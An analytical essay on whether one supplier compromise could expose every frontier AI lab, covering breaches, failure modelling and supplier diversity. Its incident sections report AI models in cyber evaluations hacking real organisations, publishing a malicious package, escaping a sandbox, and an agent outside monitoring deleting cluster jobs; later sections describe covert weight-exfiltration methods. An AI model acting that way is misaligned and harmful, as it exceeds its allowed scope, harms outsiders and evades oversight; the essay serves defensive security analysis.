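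Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but was investigating whether the thieves had obtained its private training data. Anthropic was investigating too, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These reactions are good evidence that the labs had given Mercor something they wanted to protect, but they don't establish that anyone stole it.

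A dataset of expert answers can reveal which skills a lab is trying to teach its next model and how it judges the results. A rival could use that information without the lab's weights, which Mercor would have had no reason to hold. So the worst plausible outcome was that some training know-how leaked from three labs at once.

The intruders went from Trivy to LiteLLM and then to Mercor, so the three labs could be exposed without running Trivy or LiteLLM themselves. Even a lab that had checked all its own software would have been exposed. To discover the risk, it would have had to ask its data supplier which tools the supplier's build system used, and probably which tools those tools used.

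### Irregular had a mistake, not an intruder

Irregular tests AI models for the labs before release, including tests of how well the models can hack. The labs turn off some safeguards for these tests to measure what a model can do. In the tests that went wrong, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts from Anthropic and OpenAI said that the models had no internet access, but the models did have it.

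Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular had also given its fictional company a name that matched a real website. In a few runs, models looking for the fictional company attacked the real site. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

Anthropic was the first lab to disclose the problem. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, including six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a break-in at one website a few days later, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported a similar admission from Meta the next day. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies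 in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

The victims were outsiders. In the incident that Anthropic considers the most serious, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 carried out a small supply-chain attack by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, believing that this was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

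Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had compromised Irregular. Irregular says it has no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems or a leak of their data. Anthropic says the tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. None of the four outcomes therefore occurred at a lab, and counting Irregular as a compromised supplier alongside LiteLLM would be misleading.

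This case still affected more labs than any other. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that the test machines were online until late July. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed a different incident. If an open internet connection could go unnoticed for three months, a careful intruder in the same test environment might have too.

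Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says better checks on either side could have prevented the break-ins. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

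The UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project, also involved models from two labs. Nobody had compromised the institute in this case either. OpenAI says two of the 19 incidents involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused a GitHub token that another lab's model had left where anyone could find it.

The incident that prompted Anthropic's review did involve a flaw in a supplier's product. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), they got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product from the software company JFrog that passed outside packages into the test environment. The flaw let an attacker that was already inside the lab get out. Someone could also exploit this kind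 of flaw to smuggle stolen data out of an isolated network.

### How much would the public know?

OpenAI could hardly have kept the Axios and TanStack incidents secret, because each time it had to tell its Mac users to update their apps. A lab that found the same malware on a few laptops but had no certificates to replace could have dealt with it quietly. Google had known about Gemini's break-ins since July and, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, disclosed them only after the newspaper contacted it. It had decided that it did not need to disclose them because its model had caused no harm. So these suppliers' problems probably reached more labs than the table at the start of this section lists.

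The theft of model weights would be harder to hide from investigators, though not necessarily from the public. In its reports, OpenAI said it found no evidence of stolen intellectual property. It hired outside investigators both times but has not published their findings. The labs were still investigating the Mercor case when most of the reporting appeared.

The malware in the LiteLLM and TanStack cases collected as many credentials as it could from everyone who installed it. That suits criminals who want keys to sell or use quickly, but it gets noticed. The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were removed within hours. An attacker who wanted a frontier model's weights would have good reason to work as slowly and quietly as Jia Tan did on xz.

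## Could one compromise reach every lab at once?

One poisoned component could plausibly give an attacker a foothold in every frontier lab. Stealing every lab's best model the same way looks very unlikely, because the attacker would have to succeed at several more steps in each lab. Sabotaging every lab is more likely than stealing every model but less likely than gaining a foothold everywhere.

### What would have to go right for the attacker?

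For one supplier compromise to expose every lab's weights, all of these things have to happen:

- Every lab uses the component. No chip, framework or cloud is known to serve the training clusters of all six major labs, though Linux does, and probably some of the small packages that come with it.
- The labs' exposure overlaps. They don't have to install the bad version on the same day, but the last lab has to install it before anyone sounds the alarm. The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were available for hours at most. The xz backdoor would have needed months to reach many clusters.
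- The component runs in the weight environment. The OpenAI signing job that ran the malicious version of Axios is not known to have had any link to it.
- Nobody notices in time. "Nobody" includes the supplier, security companies and all the supplier's other customers, as well as the labs.
- For theft, terabytes have to leave each lab. A saboteur can skip this.

The conditions affect one another, so it would be a mistake to guess a probability for each and multiply them. A small package that every lab uses probably has many other users, any of whom might find the malicious code. A GPU driver is certain to run in the weight environment, so a careful lab will test a new version before installing it everywhere.

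### Why shared causes matter so much

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. A reactor has several backup pumps and generators so that it can survive the loss of one. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that this redundancy can be lost if several components fail for the same reason. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply the idea to software in control systems. They describe a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" through which it affects several components. For AI labs, the cause could be a poisoned release, and the coupling mechanism would be the update system that delivers it to all of them.

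Suppose five labs, the number known to train on NVIDIA GPUs, each have a 10% chance of a serious compromise in any year. If these risks are independent, all five would be compromised in the same year once every 100,000 years on average (0.1⁵ = 0.00001).

Now suppose that a fifth of each lab's risk comes from a shared cause that hits all five together. The simplest method for this case is the beta factor model, which a handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes. It splits each component's total risk, Q, into two parts:

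Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of the risk that comes from the common cause. With Q at 10% and β at one fifth, each lab has an 8% risk of its own and a 2% risk that it shares with the others. The chance of losing all five is now about 2% a year, or once in 50 years, although each lab's total risk is still 10%.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows whether a lab's yearly risk is 10% or how much of it is common to all the labs. But shared causes dominate the risk of all five being compromised together, and this doesn't depend much on the exact share. If only 1% of each lab's risk were shared, it would still happen about once in 1,000 years, a hundred times as often as if the labs' risks were independent.

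The beta factor model is crude because it assumes a shared cause affects either every component or none. The NRC's reactor models use a more detailed method that estimates from past failures how often exactly two components fail together, exactly three, and so on. There is no comparable record for AI labs, since no theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known.

Attacks also differ from pump failures because they are deliberate. An attacker who wants to reach several labs will look for a component they share, which makes the shared part of the risk larger than random faults would suggest. An attacker who wants only one lab may limit the damage to avoid attention, as the tj-actions attacker did while targeting Coinbase.

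The labs could also share an attacker rather than a compromised supplier. A state that can break into one lab can probably break into others by separate routes, using the same skilled people. All the labs could therefore be compromised in the same year even if no single compromise reached them all.

### How much do the labs' own defences help?

A poisoned release may fail at some of the labs that use the component. One lab may block the component's outgoing connections, another may still be using last month's version, and a third may run it only on office laptops. Suppose someone has already poisoned a component that all five labs use, and that the attack has the same chance of succeeding at each lab, independently of the others.

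| Chance of success at each lab | At least one lab | At least two labs | All five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 0.03% |

These inputs are illustrative too. They show that moderately good defences make a compromise of all five labs unlikely but do much less to prevent a compromise of one or two. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting into each lab, they get into all five only 3% of the time but at least two 81% of the time. If the yearly chance that someone poisons such a component is 2%, all five labs would be compromised about once in 85 years with the weaker defences in the top row, and about once in 1,600 years at a 50% chance per lab.

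This calculation again rests on the questionable assumption that the labs' defences fail independently. Labs hire security staff from one another and from the same few companies and agencies, and they may buy the same detection tools. Suppose that half of all attacks use a method that every lab's defences miss, and the other half use one that every lab catches. Each lab still has a 50% chance of avoiding compromise, but the chance that all five are compromised is now 50% instead of 3%. The true figure is presumably somewhere between those two, but outsiders have little basis for estimating it.

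### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes a software sensor that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows it runs partly in the kernel, so a serious error in it can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent its customers' sensors a faulty configuration file, and Windows machines around the world began to crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to businesses that run critical services. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the number of working sensors was roughly back to normal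 on July 29, ten days later.

CrowdStrike normally tests new sensor software internally and releases it to early adopters first, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. These safeguards didn't cover the faulty file, which was a different type of update that described new attack techniques and went straight to the sensors. Customers who had delayed their sensor software could still crash. An automatic checker should have caught the error but had a bug. CrowdStrike was also more confident in the file because it had sent out similar ones without trouble that spring.

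The outage shows that a privileged update can affect millions of machines in thousands of organisations within hours. It also shows that a policy of delaying updates may have gaps that customers don't discover until something goes wrong.

The crash is much weaker evidence that anyone could secretly rob all those organisations. Crashing a machine takes no further instructions, searching or concealment, whereas a thief's code has to run without crashing, find the weights in each lab's own storage systems, and send them out past any limits the lab has set. The faulty file also contained settings rather than program code, so someone who controlled only that channel might have been able to crash machines but not run their own program.

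The file did not affect Mac or Linux machines. The labs train on Linux, so even a lab with CrowdStrike on every office laptop would not have lost a training cluster to this file.

Withdrawing a bad update quickly would not necessarily protect a lab. CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file for 78 minutes, and in that time a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry almost 6 terabytes, which is enough for a very large model. CrowdStrike also had reason to notice its mistake quickly, because customers' computers had crashed. A malicious file that left the machines working might have been distributed for much longer.

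### The case for a simultaneous compromise

In the most worrying scenario, an attacker hides code in an ordinary Linux component, as Jia Tan did with xz, and leaves it dormant while labs adopt the new version over a year or two. Dormant code gives few signs of its presence, so staggering updates only delays the point at which every lab is vulnerable. Once enough labs have installed the compromised version, the attacker can act against all of them on the same night, before a warning from one can help the others.

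Most of the techniques for compromising every lab at once already exist. The xz backdoor stayed inactive until it received a command that only its creator could sign. *eDySec* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting malicious Python packages, lists remote activation and code that runs only in certain places among the newer methods in supply-chain attacks. An attacker could use similar checks to activate malicious code only at AI labs.

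Using different clouds may separate the labs less than it seems to. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes NVIDIA's Container Toolkit as the backbone of many managed AI services at all the major cloud providers. Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit to NVIDIA on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. For at least those 59 days, anyone else who knew of the flaw could have used the same method against several providers' shared machines. The flaw was accidental, and most of a frontier lab's machines are not shared with other customers, but a deliberate backdoor in the toolkit would have reached the same places.

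Theft can also be fast if nothing limits it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model, so that the theft is over before anyone can react. Each server sends so little that a per-server traffic limit might not stop this, so the lab has to limit the total traffic from all of them.

### The case against

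A single piece of malicious code would have trouble working at every lab because the labs' systems differ. Code that looks for weights in an NVIDIA GPU's memory won't find Gemini's on a TPU, and code that alters PyTorch won't affect a training run in JAX. An attacker could write a separate tool for each lab, but would first have to learn how each one stores and runs its models, and a mistake at any lab could expose the whole operation. Private forks add to this work because a lab's changes may remove or break code the attacker relied on.

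Staggered updates give people time to find the problem. They don't defeat a backdoor that nobody finds, but most supply-chain malware acts right away. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) examined 16,272 malicious packages and found that 15,583 of them, about 96%, acted when someone installed or downloaded them. Security companies can catch many of these by installing new packages on an isolated machine and watching what they do. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes a cool-down, a set waiting time before a project takes a new version, as a way to let such checks finish first. However, the 96% figure covers only packages that somebody caught, and a dormant backdoor is less likely to be among them.

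The attacker's biggest problem is that wider spread raises the chance of discovery. Suppose each organisation running a backdoored component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting something wrong in a given month. If 10 organisations run the component, the backdoor has a 99% chance of going undiscovered that month. With 1,000 organisations the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is close to zero. These inputs are again made up, and the calculation assumes that the organisations look for problems in different ways. If they all rely on the same scanner, 10,000 of them may be little more likely to find the backdoor than one.

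Discovery also protects many organisations at once. Andres Freund was testing one machine when he found the xz backdoor, and within days every affected distribution was removing it. A lab that could not have found the backdoor itself could still benefit from his warning. So an attacker who uses a component that every lab shares also risks being discovered by any of its other users.

An attacker can reduce this danger by sending the malicious version only to chosen customers. This is easier through a supplier that delivers software to each customer separately than through a public package library. Dormant code is also harder to spot than active code, though Freund found the xz backdoor before anyone is known to have used it.

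The case that one compromise could reach every lab at once seems weaker than the case against it for theft, but stronger for attacks that need to run only a small amount of code.

### A foothold in every lab

One compromise giving an attacker a foothold in every lab looks quite plausible, especially if laptops and build systems count. In 2025 the Shai-Hulud attack poisoned a small number of popular packages and reached thousands of projects through routine updates, according to Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026). In 2026 one campaign affected both OpenAI and Mistral, apparently without singling out either.

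Many employees and automated jobs install software at each lab, and an attacker needs only one of them per lab to install a malicious package without checking it. It would not be very surprising if a popular package had already put malicious code on at least one machine at every frontier lab during the same week. The labs might have removed the code without telling anyone, and in most cases it would have done little harm.

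An attacker is much less likely to gain a foothold in every lab's weight environment. The attacker would need to compromise a component that all the labs install there, such as part of Linux, or find a way to get from ordinary office systems to the protected ones at every lab.

### Theft from every lab

Theft is the hardest outcome to achieve at every lab, because each lab adds another chance of getting caught. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a theft in which each day of copying carries a fixed risk of detection. If that risk is 1% a day and the copying takes 30 days, a thief has a 74% chance of finishing undetected at one lab, but a 22% chance of doing so at all of five labs if the risks are independent. Both figures assume the thief has already gained access.

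The time needed to copy a model depends heavily on the defences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers a thief who hides pieces of a model in its ordinary answers to users. The proposed defence reruns a sample of the answers on a trusted server and looks for words that the model shouldn't have chosen. This could extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) acknowledges that this defence can't close the channel completely, because a server has to send its users something.

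Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to retrain a model afterwards can compress its weights far more than normal use would allow, which might shorten a covert theft from months to days. They ran their main tests on small models, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a frontier model.

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic with Claude Opus 4, calling them "preliminary". It also requires two people to approve access to weights. Both are among the ten controls in the company's latest risk report, but Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well the limits would hold against someone who already controls a cluster. It is sensible to hide a defence's weaknesses from attackers, but doing so makes any estimate of the chance of theft much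 less certain.

A thief also has less reason to steal from every lab than from one. The best model is worth a great deal, but the fifth-best may add little, and trying to steal it could expose the first theft. A state with a backdoor in all five labs might well use it at one or two and save its access to the others for later. For this reason alone, theft from several labs seems much more likely than theft from all of them.

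### Sabotage at every lab

A saboteur, unlike a thief, may have a reason to attack every lab. A government that wanted to slow a rival country's AI industry would gain little by stopping one company if the others could carry on.

Crude sabotage, such as crashing machines or deleting files, would most resemble the CrowdStrike outage. Malicious code in a widely used driver or Linux component could do this at several labs on the same day, even without an outside connection, if the attacker had set the date in advance. The labs would notice immediately. They could probably reinstall their machines and resume training from a checkpoint, unless the attacker had deleted the checkpoints too. Recovery might take days or weeks, or longer if the attack damaged equipment.

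Subtle sabotage, such as making a model slightly worse or giving it a hidden behaviour, is harder to carry out at every lab at once, because the attacker has to interfere with training code that differs from lab to lab and can't easily test the result. It may also be much harder to detect. At Anthropic, an AI agent outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, which the company believes was a mistake. According to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. An agent or intruder that had changed a few settings might have gone unnoticed.

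Sabotage of a finished model is easier to check for. An intruder who controls an inference server can alter the answers users receive, and rerunning a sample of the queries on a trusted server could reveal the changes. The trusted server needs to run different software, since a shared poisoned component could make both servers give the same wrong answer. Rerunning queries also wouldn't reveal changes made to the weights during training, because both servers would run the same altered model.

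## Would a wider mix of suppliers make labs safer?

A wider mix of suppliers would make it harder to attack every frontier lab at once, but it could make it easier to steal a model from at least one of them. Security experts had many of the same arguments over Microsoft about twenty years ago.

### The argument over Windows

A computing monoculture is a large group of users who rely on the same product, so that one flaw or compromise affects them all. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Windows, with about 94% of the US consumer market, had created a dangerous monoculture. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers would not help if the same attack worked on them. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to require that no operating system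 run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

According to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the paper's publisher was a trade group that had criticised Microsoft before. But the basic argument didn't depend on disliking Microsoft. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of choosing a popular product the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer to target common products, and malware spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are running the software it exploits.

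Others doubted that diversity was worth the trouble. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Bradner (2004) called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant", because buyers could hardly find more than three operating systems for personal computers.

Geer and colleagues worried most about the millions of ordinary PCs whose owners knew little about security. They thought society could protect a few unique, valuable targets by concentrating defences on them. A frontier lab's training cluster is much more like one of those targets than like a home PC in 2003, so their paper supports diversifying AI labs' suppliers less strongly than it may seem to.

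Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that computers with the same software still have different settings, firewalls and updates, and that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the original argument had played down the drawbacks of diversity. One operating system locked down by experts can be far more secure than two maintained by less expert staff, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest product. Schneier still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems people already had.

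The US Air Force had to make a decision about this in 2007, when it was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop of experts to assess the plan. Their report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, covers three kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Which is safer? |
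|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | One product, because experts can prepare a single careful set-up |
| Technology | Flaws in the product itself | A mix, because one attack won't work everywhere |
| Trust | Machines that trust each other too much | One product, because a mix gives the attacker more ways in |

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead because its experts believed that configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, though they had no data to confirm this. They also recommended automated diversity, which randomly rearranges each copy of a program in memory so that an attack written for one copy will probably just crash another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

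Automated diversity is now standard in Linux and Windows, but it does little against a malicious update. The attacker's code arrives as part of the program, so the computer rearranges it with the rest and it still runs. For diversity to help against supply-chain compromises, a lab would need products that different people wrote and released.

In a later article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, Geer accepted that making all computers alike has advantages, and so does making them all different.

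### Do different products have different weaknesses?

A second supplier adds little protection if the same attack works on both. The best-known test of this idea looked at programming mistakes rather than attacks. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems, such as aircraft controls, more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

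Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a version of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before they ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

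The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and the shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard in the same way for everyone. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's rounding.

Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. In the original paper, they had tested one small program and cautioned that the result did not mean that voting never works.

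A new version of the experiment supports both their finding and their caution. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with a predicted 115. Changing the agent often made no difference, since 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting still helped, as a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times.

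Taking a majority vote across machines can protect the correctness of an answer, but it doesn't keep the model's weights secret, because every machine needs its own copy.

In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2013), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues examined 2,270 published security flaws in 11 operating systems from 1994 to 2011 and counted how many affected more than one system.

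| Pair of operating systems | Flaws in each | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| Debian and Ubuntu (both Linux) | 213 and 90 | 15 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 153 and 213 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 |

Unrelated systems shared very few flaws, which is good evidence that real diversity is possible. But the counts of shared flaws are probably too low. Garcia and colleagues warn that the public database they used is incomplete, and that they would have missed a flaw recorded under the name of a shared component, such as the Linux kernel. The figure for Debian and Ubuntu looks especially low, since Ubuntu is built largely from Debian's packages.

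These studies are only partly relevant to a supply-chain compromise. Two programmers working separately may make the same mistake, but they won't both plant the same backdoor by accident. Products developed independently should therefore protect a lab better against a malicious release than Knight and Leveson's results suggest. But competing products often share code. The xz backdoor got into test versions of both Debian and Fedora because both used the same compression library, and several rival inference servers had the same flaw because their developers had copied each other's code.

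### Does the attacker need one breach or all of them?

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find each other's addresses. An attacker who wants to shut the service down has to disable all 13, so the extra servers help. But if breaking into any one server were enough to corrupt the whole service, the extra servers would give an attacker 13 chances instead of one.

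Similarly, keeping more copies of model weights can make theft easier, because a thief needs only one, but it can also make sabotage harder, because someone who wants to stop a lab's work may have to disable every copy.

Suppose each platform (a type of chip plus the software and cloud it depends on) has a 5% chance per year of a breach that lets the attacker steal or shut down everything on it. The 5% is only illustrative. Suppose also that breaches of different platforms are independent.

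| The lab's arrangement | Yearly risk of theft | Yearly risk that all work stops |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 5% | 5% |
| Full copies on three platforms | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Two suppliers, both needed to reach the weights | 0.25% | 9.75% |

With three platforms, the chance that none is breached in a year is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, which leaves a 14.3% chance that a thief gets a copy from at least one. The chance that all three are breached is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Compared with using one platform, keeping copies on three makes theft almost three times as likely and a complete shutdown 400 times less likely.

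The three-platform lab could get its risk of theft back down to 5% only by reducing the risk on each platform to about 1.7%. It would have to defend each one about three times as well as the one-platform lab defends its only platform, probably with a security team that has three times as much to learn. This is a good argument for Schneier's preference for guarding one system well.

The same reasoning applies to five labs. In the next table, a breach of a platform counts as exposing every lab that keeps weights there. This overstates the danger, because a lab's own defences may stop the attacker.

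| Yearly result | All five share one platform | Each has its own platform | All five keep copies on the same three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one lab loses its weights | 5% | 22.6% | 14.3% |
| All five lose their weights | 5% | 0.00003% | 14.3% |
| Average number of labs that lose weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Giving each lab its own platform almost eliminates the risk that all five have models stolen in the same year. But at least one lab would have a model stolen about every four and a half years, instead of every 20. Separate platforms spread the thefts out without changing the average number of labs affected.

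A wider mix of suppliers may well make the risk from theft worse, since a state that has stolen one frontier model may gain little from a second. But a wider mix is clearly better against an attack meant to stop all AI development in a country.

In the worst arrangement in the table, every lab uses the same three platforms, and the industry seems to be moving in roughly that direction. OpenAI and Anthropic once had no cloud provider in common, but they now share four, because each added providers to depend less on any single one. The risk is lower than the table suggests if a lab keeps its best weights with only one or two of its providers.

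The monoculture penalty could change these results, because a platform shared by all five labs is a more attractive target than one used by a single lab. If sharing made the platform five times as likely to be breached, at 5% rather than about 1%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% whether the labs shared a platform or each used a different one. But a popular platform also attracts more researchers who look for flaws, which lowers the risk. Nobody has good figures for either effect.

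### Making a thief defeat two suppliers

A second supplier can help protect a lab against theft if an attacker has to get past both suppliers rather than either one. If each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is a twentieth of the risk with one supplier.

A lab could do this fairly easily for stored weights by encrypting each checkpoint and splitting the key between two companies' key services, so that neither part is useful alone. Engineers at the messaging app Signal designed a system for recovering users' keys that splits each secret among protected machines in three clouds, with hardware from Intel, AMD and Amazon.

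A split key doesn't protect weights in use, because accelerators generally hold them unencrypted. On a running cluster, the second supplier's barrier has to be between the weights and the outside world. For example, a lab could limit outgoing traffic with a gateway that contains no hardware or software from its accelerator supplier. A malicious GPU driver could then read the weights but not send them out quickly, unless the attacker had also compromised the gateway. A lab that bought both its GPUs and its gateway from NVIDIA would lose much of this benefit.

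The 0.25% figure depends heavily on the two barriers having different weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that two defences, A and B, both miss an attack:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that defences A and B, respectively, miss an attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose each defence misses 5% of attacks on average, and half of all attacks come over the network and half in software updates.

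- If each defence misses 5% of both kinds, the covariance is zero, and 0.25% of attacks get past both.
- If both miss 10% of the malicious updates and no network attacks, 0.5% get past both.
- If A misses 10% of the malicious updates and B misses 10% of the network attacks, but neither misses any of the other kind, nothing gets past both.

Two ordinary defences with different weaknesses can protect better than two excellent ones with the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about tools that detect intruders, but the point applies equally to suppliers. A lab with two suppliers should not assume that their risks are separate, and should ask what could compromise both at once.

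Physical attacks on confidential computing weaken products from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel alike, as Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. So splitting a secret between AMD and Intel machines may add little protection if the same person can spend time alone with both. Shared logins are a more ordinary problem. If one administrator account can change the security settings on both suppliers' products, a thief who steals that account doesn't need to break either product's defenses.

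Even imperfect separation helps a lot. If a tenth of each supplier's 5% risk comes from a cause that affects both, the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%, which is still much lower than the 5% risk of a single supplier failing.

The disadvantage is that the lab now depends on both suppliers to keep running. An attacker who only wants to stop the lab can disable either one, and the chance of disabling at least one is 9.75%. A lab can reduce this risk by having a tested way to replace a broken barrier, but it should not be able to switch the barrier off in a hurry. When LiteLLM relaxed one of its release rules to speed up bug fixes, an attacker published a malicious version the same week.

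### What would a mix cost a lab?

Labs have added new chips and clouds mainly because they needed more computing power, so they are already paying much of the cost of diversity. Garcia and colleagues list some of the costs for any organisation: buying the products, managing a more complicated system, keeping the parts consistent and recovering from more complicated failures. Schneier thought two products would cost less than twice as much as one, since some of the expertise overlaps. After the 2003 paper, most businesses bet that diversifying would cost more than it was worth, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*.

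The scarcest resource may be people who can check suppliers' software. Someone who can inspect NVIDIA's driver for signs of tampering doesn't automatically know how to do the same for the software behind TPUs or Trainium. A lab that uses all three kinds of chip needs expertise in each, or it has to trust some suppliers more than others.

A second kind of chip also slows research, because engineers have to retune their code for it and can't move a half-finished training run from GPUs to TPUs in an afternoon. The 0.0125% risk of a complete shutdown is therefore a little misleading. A lab that lost one of its three platforms could keep working, but unless it had spare machines, it would lose much of its computing power and perhaps weeks of work. Anthropic would have lost about half its fleet if it had lost Trainium at the end of 2025.

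Each platform also adds code that a lab must trust, including a driver, a compiler, firmware and tools that convert models between platforms' formats, which need access to the weights. The systems that copy models between platforms can give an intruder a path from one cluster to the next, the sort of trust attack that worried participants in the Air Force workshop. A lab can limit this risk by giving each cluster its own administrators and credentials, and by moving models only through a narrow, monitored connection.

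A lab doesn't have to put every model on every platform, however. It could keep its best unreleased model on one well-defended platform and use the others for research or for models it has already released. In the earlier example, the risk of losing the best model would then stay at 5% instead of rising to 14.3%. If that platform failed, the lab could still use the others, though it might have to wait before running its best model on them.

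AI may make some kinds of diversity much cheaper. Having several teams write the same program used to multiply the cost, but Shape of Code points out that coding agents can now do it for little money. A lab could have its own models write private replacements for some of the small open-source packages that all the labs probably share. A malicious release of the public package would then not reach the lab. But Ron and colleagues' results suggest that different labs' replacements would often contain the same mistakes. Fewer outsiders would be looking for those mistakes, and the lab would also have to trust the model that wrote the code.

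### Should governments encourage diversity?

The best argument for government action is that a lab doesn't bear all the risk its choice of supplier creates. Each lab that joins a popular platform makes it a slightly better target, which adds to the risk for every other customer too. A lab comparing prices and speeds has little reason to consider the risk to others.

Geer and colleagues' 50% limit would be an awkward way to reduce this risk for AI. Most frontier labs train on NVIDIA GPUs, so a limit would force some changes. But if every lab met it by buying half its chips from NVIDIA and half from Google, a compromise of either supplier could still affect every lab. The industry would appear more diverse, but each lab would be exposed to two suppliers instead of one.

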